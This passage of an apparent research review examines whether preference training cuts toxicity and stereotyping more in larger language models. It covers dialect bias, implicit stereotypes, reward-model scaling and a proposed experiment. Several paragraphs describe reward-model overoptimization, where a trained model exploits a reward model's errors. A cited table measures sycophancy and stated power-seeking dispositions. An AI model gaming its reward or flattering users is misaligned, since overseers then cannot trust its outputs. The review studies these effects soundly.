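In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) repeated the dialect test on models they had tuned themselves, which avoids comparing different model generations. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and two other preference methods, and Mistral 7B with DPO, mostly on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Covert associations barely changed under any method, while overt ones changed more easily. Translating the preference data into African American English did not meaningfully reduce the bias either.

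Other parts of the original result did not replicate. Llama 3 associated both very negative and very positive traits with African American English, and neutral traits with the standard dialect, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found mostly negative associations. The overt associations were also unfavourable in all the models Barnhart and colleagues tested. They trained only with LoRA and acknowledge that they did not vary model size much. Their study supports the claim that preference training leaves covert prejudice largely in place, but does not test the claim about size.

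The preference data and reward models may be part of the reason. Hofmann and colleagues note that common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often give lower scores to text in African American English and are, on average, about 4% less accurate on it. Training with such a reward model could even strengthen the prejudice.

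Newer models still have the problem. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten models and found that all ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than the standard dialect, with the most negative associations overall for Nigerian Pidgin.

### Explicit and implicit stereotypes in Llama models

Two studies of Llama models come closer to the comparison needed here because they include base models, tuned models and more than one size. Both adapt a psychological test in which people pair words for social groups with other words, such as "good" and "bad".

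Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, tested six kinds of stereotype, including ones about race, gender, age and disability. In the implicit test, the model chose two words from a mixed list to complete a sentence. In the explicit test, it rated its agreement with a stereotyped statement. As Llama base models increased in size from 1B to 405B, the share of stereotyped answers fell to 3% on the explicit test but rose to about 72% on the implicit test.

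Implicit toxicity may rise with model size partly because larger models understand the task better. The list held five words for each group, so a model that picked two at random would give a stereotyped answer 28% of the time. An unbiased model that always picked one word from each group would do so 50% of the time. Still, 72% is well above both figures. The models also differed in the amount of training data, so size is not the only possible cause.

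Zhao and colleagues then trained the 1B and 3B models with DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness data. Explicit stereotyping fell almost to zero in the 3B model and also declined in the 1B model, while implicit stereotyping stayed roughly stable in both. This is the most direct evidence on preference training at two sizes, but both models are small.

By contrast, Meta's own tuned 405B model had a higher explicit score than the base model (21% versus 3%) and a slightly lower implicit score (68% versus 72%), averaged over the six stereotypes. The base model's explicit score was so low that there was little to reduce. That low score may partly reflect neutral answers, which count as free of stereotypes.

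Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 70B before and after Meta's tuning, using 9,232 prompts that asked explicitly or implicitly about the same associations:

| Model | Explicit bias | Implicit bias |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 49.6% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, Instruct | 8.1% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 61.1% | 97.3% |

An unbiased model would score about 0% on the explicit prompts and 50% on the implicit ones. Tuning the 70B model made it much less likely to endorse a link between "black" and negative words, but much more likely to pair them. The tuned 8B model did worse than the tuned 70B model on both tests. Sun and colleagues do not give comparable scores for the 8B base model, so the study does not show whether tuning worked better at 70B.

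Sun and colleagues found that the tuned models tended to represent "black" and "white" as colours rather than races. When names associated with each race replaced these words, the tuned 70B model's implicit bias was only 38.5%. They suggest that a model does not apply its safety training when it does not recognise race in the prompt. But some of the 91.4% may reflect the ordinary symbolism of colours rather than a stereotype about people, so the increase is not good evidence that tuning made the model more prejudiced in general.

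Studies of other models also differ. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) found that explicit bias fell and implicit bias rose from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, but it compared model generations rather than sizes of one model. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) used CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model favours the more stereotyped of two similar sentences. DPO left this bias almost unchanged in OLMo 2 1B, which favoured the more stereotyped sentence 59.1% of the time after SFT and 59.9% after DPO, where 50% would mean no preference.

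### Adding a test for implicit toxicity

An evaluator who has already saved outputs from base and tuned models can add a test for subtler harm in five steps.

1. **Run paired prompts.** Use sentences with the same meaning in two dialects, or sentences that differ only in the group they mention. For open models, calculate stereotype strength for the base and tuned model at every size, with several wordings, because small changes in a prompt can shift the probabilities. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) rates texts both singly and in pairs. As its title indicates, the choice affects the result, so the format must stay the same across sizes. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) compares seven kinds of task and finds that stereotyping depends on the task, which is a reason to use at least two.

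2. **Score the outputs with an implicit-hate classifier.** Choose one trained on implicit toxicity and keep its version fixed, to avoid drift. Then have people label a sample of outputs from each model to see how much the classifier misses. If it misses more at larger sizes, its scores will exaggerate any growth in the reduction.

3. **Have people or a language model judge a sample.** The sample must include outputs with low toxicity scores, since that is where implicit toxicity usually appears. Hide the model's name and size from the judges, and give them the prompt as well as the reply. A simple rubric has five labels: overt abuse, implicit toxicity, factual mention or criticism of abuse, refusal, and other harmless text. For implicit toxicity, judges should name the group or person affected and put the implied claim into plain words. If they cannot, the reply should not get that label.

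4. **Check agreement between judges.** Have at least two people label the same few hundred outputs, and calculate kappa separately for each size and for base and tuned models. Raw agreement can mislead when toxicity is rare. If two judges each flag 4% of outputs and agree on 95% of all outputs, kappa is only 0.35, because they flag the same output just 1.5% of the time. A language model judge needs the same check against people. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo recognised only 68.8% of its own implicitly toxic replies.

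5. **Report each kind of toxicity separately.** Give the rates of overt abuse, implicit toxicity and refusal for the base and tuned model at each size, with confidence intervals.

To estimate the total toxicity rate, let *h* be the share of outputs that score above the classifier's threshold, and let p_high and p_low be the shares that judges find toxic above and below it:

total toxicity rate = h · p_high + (1 − h) · p_low

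If 3% of outputs score above the classifier's threshold, and judges find that 80% of those and 12 of 300 sampled low-scoring outputs are toxic, the estimated toxicity rate is 6.3%, more than twice the classifier's rate. But 12 out of 300 is consistent with a true share of about 2% to 7% among low-scoring outputs. Reliably distinguishing a 4% share at one model size from a 6% share at another would take about 1,900 judged outputs per model, so a language model judge checked by people may be the only affordable option.

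### Whether the overstatement grows with size

Suppose preference training removes all overt abuse and leaves implicit toxicity unchanged. The absolute reduction in overt abuse is then also the absolute reduction in total toxicity, so it overstates nothing. The relative reduction is different:

relative reduction in total toxicity = E / (E + I)

Suppose preference training removes all of a model's overt toxicity and none of its implicit toxicity. A classifier that detects only overt abuse would show a 100% reduction. This overstates the true relative reduction by I / (E + I), the implicit share of the base model's toxicity, where E and I are the base model's rates of overt and implicit toxicity. If E is 20% at both sizes and I is 5% in the smaller model and 10% in the larger, the true relative reductions are 80% and 67%, so the overstatement grows from 20 to 33 percentage points.

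Under this assumption, the answer depends on whether the implicit share of toxicity grows with size in base models. The results for T5, RoBERTa and the Llama base models suggest that it does, but the GPT-2 results do not. All of these tests measure stereotypes in artificial tasks. If larger models also write insinuations that classifiers are less likely to detect, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, a classifier that detects some implicit toxicity would overstate the reduction further.

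Several studies found that preference training changed explicit prejudice more than implicit prejudice, which is fairly good evidence that overt measures overstate the relative reduction in toxicity. They plausibly overstate it more in larger models, but the evidence for this is weak. No study here measures both overt and implicit toxicity in the ordinary outputs of base and preference-trained models across a range of sizes. Until one does, if a classifier of overt toxicity shows a relative reduction that grows with model size, that result should count as evidence about overt abuse only.

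## Why the reduction might grow with model size

The relative reduction in toxicity grows between 7B and 13B for Llama 2-Chat but hardly changes for Tulu 2, which starts from the same base models. A larger reduction in larger models could have several causes. Larger base models may have more toxicity to remove, larger models may follow instructions better, larger reward models may judge replies better, or the preference data may happen to suit the largest models. There are also reasons to expect the reduction to stay constant or shrink as models get larger.

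### More toxicity to remove

If preference training reduces toxicity to about the same level at every model size, the absolute reduction is larger at sizes where the base model is more toxic, as it is for Llama 2-Chat and Code Llama on ToxiGen.

But this can't be the whole explanation. Base toxicity barely changed with size in Pythia models above 2.8B or across NVIDIA's models. In Anthropic's red teaming, the harmlessness score improved with size for the RLHF models but not for the plain language models.

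An evaluator can test this explanation without training anything, by choosing prompts for each model size so that every base model is equally toxic on its own set. If the reduction still grows with size on those prompts, something else must contribute. The evaluator should select prompts using half of the completions and measure toxicity on the other half, because prompts that scored unusually high or low by chance would otherwise distort the comparison.

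### Following a role or an instruction

Larger models may be better at acting out a role, whether a prompt describes it or training has taught it. If so, the reduction should grow most with model size when the prompt asks for civil text, and larger models should also comply more with requests for toxic text.

Earlier evidence is mixed. Anthropic's HHH prompt, combined with a request for non-toxic text, lowered toxicity more in larger models. In InstructGPT, the toxicity reduction from an instruction to be respectful showed no clear trend with model size, but the 6B and 175B models followed the request for offensive text far more than the 1.3B model did.

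Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) studied a similar ability, moral self-correction, which means avoiding harmful output when told to. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, they tested eight sizes of RLHF model, from 810M to 175B parameters, and found that the ability appeared at 22B. They measured stereotyping and discrimination, not toxicity.

One of their tests, BBQ, uses questions that the accompanying text does not answer, such as whether a grandfather or a grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. A biased model picks the stereotyped answer instead of answering that there is not enough information. At 175B parameters, an instruction to avoid stereotypes cut the bias score by about 43%, and having the model first write out how to avoid them cut it by about 84%.

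The BBQ result is weak evidence for a threshold, because models below 22B had bias scores near zero even without an instruction, so there was almost nothing to correct. The gender test, Winogender, avoids this problem. It measures how closely a model's choice of pronouns follows the real share of women in each occupation. Without an instruction, this correlation was about 0.6 at every size, and an instruction lowered it only in models of 22B or larger.

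The same study shows that the effect of RLHF can grow with model size because larger models start with more bias. More RLHF reduced BBQ bias most in the 175B model, but it had no clear effect at any size on Winogender, where the starting bias was similar across sizes. Ganguli and colleagues compared only models trained with 50 to 1,000 steps of RLHF, so they did not measure the full change from a base model.

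The 22B threshold does not seem to be general. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) found the ability in Microsoft's 3.8B Phi-3, which did better on BBQ than Llama 2 models of up to 70B. The paper credits Phi-3's safety training. It tested models from unrelated families, so neither 3.8B nor 22B is a reliable cut-off for another family.

For toxicity itself, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, had six tuned models of 2.6B to 7B parameters complete 500 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and then revise their own completions. The short instruction asked for "clear, respectful, and non-toxic" text, and the detailed one also banned hate speech, personal attacks and profanity. Two of the models belong to the same family:

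| Model | Instruction | Average toxicity before | After one revision | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Short | 0.646 | 0.351 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Short | 0.557 | 0.194 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Detailed | 0.650 | 0.244 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Detailed | 0.573 | 0.191 | 67% |

The 3B model benefited from an instruction that spelled out the forbidden content, while the 7B model did almost as well without that detail. This fits the idea that larger models need less explanation of an abstract norm, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The results do not support the other half of the prediction, because when the detailed instruction asked for toxic text, average toxicity on non-toxic prompts rose to 0.840 in the 3B model but only 0.778 in the 7B model.

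*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) disputes that any of this reflects moral understanding, because models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback. If that is right, an instruction can still lower a toxicity score, but the drop is evidence that the model follows the instruction's wording, and it may not carry over to prompts without the instruction.

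### Better reward models

A reward model has to recognise that a request is harmful before it can decide whether a helpful reply deserves a high or a low score. Larger reward models seem to be better at this. Bai and colleagues trained Anthropic's reward models with the loss

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ · harmlessness loss

and varied the weight λ. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in the 13M reward model but only 1.5% in the 52B one. A developer with a large reward model can therefore put more weight on harmlessness at little cost in helpfulness. These figures measure how well the reward models predicted workers' choices, not how toxic the resulting language models were.

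Size also improved accuracy in general, but slowly. For the helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues fitted

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. By this formula, making the reward model four times larger helps about as much as doubling the data.

Larger reward models also hold up better when another model trains against them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6B reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, from 3M to 3B parameters, on its choices, and then trained a 1.2B language model against each of these. The score from the 6B judge rose at first and then fell as the language model learned to exploit the smaller reward model's errors. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the data:

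R(d) = d · (α − β · log d), with d = √KL

The constant α was nearly the same for every reward model, while β fell as the reward model grew. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, at a height of β · d. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is about 1.36, at a KL divergence of about 7.4. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.4, the peak rises to about 1.79, at a KL divergence of about 20. The larger reward model thus allows a larger gain and more training before the true reward starts to fall.

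If larger reward models explain why the reduction grows, it should grow with language model size only when the reward model gets larger too. The main studies fit this pattern. OpenAI used a single 6B reward model and found no clear trend under the respectful instruction, whereas Anthropic's red-teaming study used reward models the same size as its language models and found a gain that grew with size on one of its measures. But the projects also differed in their preference data, starting models and tests, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

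Rejection sampling counts somewhat against the explanation, since it was already hard to attack at 2.7B with a reward model of that size.

DPO scores replies using the language model's own probabilities, so the scoring model grows with the language model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve also fits this type of training when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of a reply. Tulu 2's relative reduction in average toxicity did not grow with model size, although more accurate scoring by larger models should make DPO's gain grow too.

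### Preference data from 52B models

The larger toxicity reduction in Anthropic's larger models could also be a side effect of its data collection and training. The comparisons came almost entirely from 52B models, which probably put small models at a disadvantage, and Bai and colleagues stopped some training runs early because they became unstable.

If this caused the trend, collecting comparisons from models of every size should weaken or remove it. No one seems to have tried this with Anthropic's models, but Bai and colleagues found that the source of the data matters at 52B. They trained two RLHF models for helpfulness on equal amounts of data. One used only comparisons from the original context-distilled model, while the other took a third of its data from newer RLHF models. Workers clearly preferred the second model. The newer data contained better replies and was probably closer to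 what the model wrote during training, so the reward model could score such replies more accurately.

A similar problem may affect reward models. On a summarisation dataset, Bai and colleagues found that the way reward models learned changed fairly sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They suspect this is related to the summaries having been generated by a 6B model. When results jump as model size increases, the jump may therefore occur near the size of the model that generated the data.

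In Deng and colleagues' online DPO, each model writes its own training replies, which removes part of the mismatch. The gain was smaller at 13B than at 7B, which fits the data explanation, though the fixed 7B reward model could also explain it.

### Refusing is easy to learn

Bai and colleagues argue that refusing is easy to learn and hard to improve on. If so, the gain in harmlessness should level off early, both during training and as models grow.

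Their experiments on detecting unusual requests provide some support. They trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, using only ten harmful examples. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5. The classifier reached 0.86 with the 13M model and 0.94 with the 52B model. Even a tiny model therefore contains much of the information needed to refuse, although using that information reliably in conversation may be harder.

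During RLHF at 52B, the model's harmlessness score reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while its helpfulness score stayed within the usual range. Llama 2-Chat's near-zero toxicity at every size is also consistent with early saturation.

Saturation is less likely when the test prompts aren't requests a model could refuse. If the prompt is a half-finished sentence from a web page, a model trained on few toxic examples may continue it. Larger models could also keep getting better at subtler replies, such as explaining why a request is harmful, but this would barely change a toxicity classifier's scores.

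### Reward and the square root of KL divergence

The square-root relation between reward and KL divergence, which Bai and colleagues observed during much of RLHF, follows from two approximations. Let ε be the size of a small change that training makes to the model. The KL divergence is zero when ε is zero and can never be negative, so it starts at its minimum. Near a minimum a smooth curve is approximately a parabola:

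KL ≈ a · ε²

The reward is not at a maximum or minimum at the start, because earlier training did not aim at it. A small step in the right direction therefore raises it in proportion:

reward gain ≈ b · ε

Combining the two gives

reward gain ≈ (b / √a) · √KL

so doubling the gain takes four times the KL divergence. The relation breaks down when the change is too large for these approximations.

When models of different sizes shared a 52B reward model, their lines were nearly parallel. Bai and colleagues use this to explain why the Elo gain from RLHF was roughly constant across sizes. They also suggest that a small model's training run could help predict a larger model's final reward.

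A constant gain also requires every model to move the same distance. Suppose the slope is 0.3 at both of two sizes, but training takes the smaller model to a KL divergence of 25 and the larger to 36. The gains are then 1.5 and 1.8, or about 260 and 310 Elo points. Distances may have differed in Bai and colleagues' experiments, because they trained larger models for longer, as training was more robust at larger sizes. Training every model for the same number of steps would not guarantee equal distances either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a 6B model had moved less far than a 1.2B model after the same number of steps.

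The slope also has a statistical meaning. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that

reward gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The model's size does not appear, so size can matter only through the other quantities, such as the spread of rewards among the starting model's replies.

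This spread may depend on the toxicity rate. Suppose toxic replies receive *g* units less reward than all other replies, which are equally good. If a share B of the replies is toxic, then σ = g · √(B(1 − B)), which is 0.30*g* at a toxicity rate of 10% and 0.40*g* at 20%. These rewards are not normally distributed, but for small changes the largest possible gain is still about σ · √(2 · KL). The more toxic base model would therefore have a slope about a third steeper, because it produces more toxic replies that training can make less likely.

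The number of comparisons matters surprisingly little. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the best achievable reward rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The pattern held for reward models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters, but a single 4B language model wrote all the replies, so the experiments do not test whether the gain depends on the language model's size.

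Gao and colleagues trained 1.2B and 6B language models against the same reward model. The 6B model gained less because it started with better replies, though both models reached their best true reward at almost the same KL divergence. The reduction in toxicity could instead grow with model size, because larger base models often start out about as toxic as smaller ones or more toxic.

The same gain in reward can produce different reductions in toxicity, depending on the starting rate. If the gain always divided the odds of toxic output by 5, it would lower a toxicity rate of 10% to about 2.2%, a reduction of 7.8 points, and a rate of 20% to about 4.8%, a reduction of 15.2 points.

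### What changes inside the model

A feed-forward neuron makes certain words more likely when it is active. Training could reduce toxicity by changing the words a neuron promotes, which would delete the toxic feature, or by keeping the neuron inactive, which would bypass it.

DPO seems to bypass toxic features rather than remove them. A 2024 study by Andrew Lee and others, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that the tuned model avoided the regions of its parameters that produce toxic text, but the toxicity learned in pretraining remained. That study mainly used a 355M version of GPT-2. The multilingual experiment on mGPT, at 1.3B, fits this account, since the activation of its toxic neurons fell after DPO. So does the finding that ordinary fine-tuning can bring back most of the toxicity a developer's tuning removed.

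The implications of bypassing for larger models are unclear. A small redirection might be enough at any size, which would give a constant relative reduction. Or a larger model might have more ways of producing toxic text, so that training blocks a smaller share of them. Testing this would require measuring the same features before and after DPO in models of several sizes from the same family.

Instructions seem to work in a related way. Lee and colleagues compared a model's average activations while it wrote its original completion and while it wrote its revised one. The shift pointed in a similar direction to the difference between non-toxic and toxic prompts, and the similarity was closer than when the instruction only asked for a shorter text. When they added the shift directly to the activations of six models that had received no instruction to revise, toxicity fell more in every model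 than it had with the detailed instruction. The experiment shows how a prompt can reduce toxicity, but it does not show whether preference training uses the same direction or whether the effect grows with model size.

### Size of the gain and effort to reach a target

Researchers can train every model by the same amount and compare the reductions in toxicity, or set a target toxicity rate and compare how much training each model needs to reach it. The results can differ, because a larger model might have a bigger reduction only because it started out more toxic, yet need more training to reach a toxicity rate of 1%.

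In October 2026, Canale published preregistered measurements of effort for Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5B to 72B. The study models the effort as

effort = a · N^α

where N is the number of parameters. Effort here is training compute, which for a fixed number of examples grows in proportion to N. An exponent of 1 therefore means that every size needs the same number of examples, and a lower one means that larger models need fewer. All sizes used the same low-rank fine-tuning recipe, and a run counted as successful only if general knowledge, measured on a test called MMLU, stayed within two points of its starting value.

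| Behaviour | Rate before training, as size increases | Target | Exponent for compute | Interval adjusted for five analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers (truthfulness) | Falls from 53% to 12% | 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | 37% to 48%, little trend | 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreeing with the user's view (sycophancy) | Rises from 61% to 96% | 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

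For a model ten times larger, the fitted number of examples falls by a factor of about 11 for truthfulness and 3 for stated dispositions. For sycophancy, the direction of the change is undetermined because the interval includes both decreases and increases. Two extra runs at 72B lowered the sycophancy exponent to 0.83 but did not determine the direction.

For sycophancy, the largest model's rate had to fall by about 41 points to reach the target and the smallest model's by only 6, but the larger models did not clearly need more examples. For truthfulness, the largest model started only two points above the target, so it is unsurprising that it needed little training. When Canale changed the target to half of each model's starting rate, the truthfulness exponent rose to 0.57, but its interval was too wide to classify it.

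The exponents also tended to rise when the fit left out the smallest models, so the advantage of size may fade near 72B. The results for truthfulness and dispositions replicated on Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, with exponents of −0.53 and 0.30, although the exponent for dispositions depended on the smallest model.

Canale did not measure toxicity or use RLHF, so these exponents cannot be applied to the toxicity reduction from preference training. The closest evidence on toxicity suggests the opposite trend, as NVIDIA's larger models stayed more toxic after the same fine-tuning on harmless text. An equivalent toxicity study would record how many preference pairs each model size needs to reach a fixed toxicity rate, then repeat the analysis with a target of half the base model's rate.

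### Separating the explanations

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger base models are more toxic | Absolute reduction follows base toxicity; growth disappears on prompts matched for base toxicity | Fits Llama 2 on ToxiGen; cannot explain Anthropic's red-teaming trend |
| Larger models follow instructions better | Growth is strongest when the prompt asks for civil text; larger models also comply more with toxic requests | Fits the HHH prompt; mixed for InstructGPT and Qwen2.5 |
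| Larger reward models judge better | Growth when the reward model's size matches the language model's, none when it is fixed | Strong for reward models themselves; indirect for toxicity |
| Comparisons come from the largest model | Growth weakens when each size supplies its own comparisons | Plausible for Anthropic; not tested across its sizes |
| Refusing is easy to learn | Tuned models reach the floor at every size | Fits Llama 2-Chat; less relevant to unfinished sentences |
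| Reward rises equally with √KL at every size | Constant reward gain at equal KL divergence | Near-parallel lines at Anthropic; rewards, not toxicity |
| Larger models start with better replies | Gain shrinks with size under a fixed reward model | Gao and colleagues' comparison of 1.2B and 6B |

Base toxicity is the best-supported explanation, because when tuned models end up at similar toxicity levels, those that started out more toxic must show a larger reduction. Larger reward models are clearly more accurate, but it is still uncertain whether this makes the toxicity reduction grow. The data explanation deserves more attention than it gets, since it could produce a size trend that disappears when another developer collects comparisons differently.

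A single experiment could test most of these explanations. It would train Pythia models of 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B with PPO, on preference data that includes many choices between toxic and civil replies. The two smaller models would each train under four conditions:

| | Comparisons from the 6.9B model | Comparisons from the model's own size |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9B reward model | Condition A | Condition B |
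| Reward model of the model's own size | Condition C | Condition D |

All four conditions are the same for the 6.9B model, so the design has nine combinations. Running each with three random seeds would require 27 training runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 percentage points, the experiment could detect an effect of about 5 points from changing either the reward model or the data at one of the smaller sizes.

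If small models improve when they train against the 6.9B reward model, the larger reward model's better judgement explains part of the trend. If they improve when the comparisons come from models of their own size, the source of the data explains part of it. The evaluator would then score every model on prompts matched for base toxicity, once with no instruction, once with a request for civil text and once with a request for toxic text. If the growth disappears on the matched prompts, that suggests base toxicity is the cause, while growth that appears only with an instruction suggests instruction following.

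Saving checkpoints throughout training would also allow comparisons at equal KL divergence from the starting model, to check whether larger models' toxicity falls more for the same amount of change or they just change more. Rejection sampling with the same reward models would show whether a reward model can give high scores to harmless replies that RLHF fails to train the language model to produce. The main limitation is that the models only go up to 6.9B parameters, so the experiment would miss an ability that first appears at 22B.
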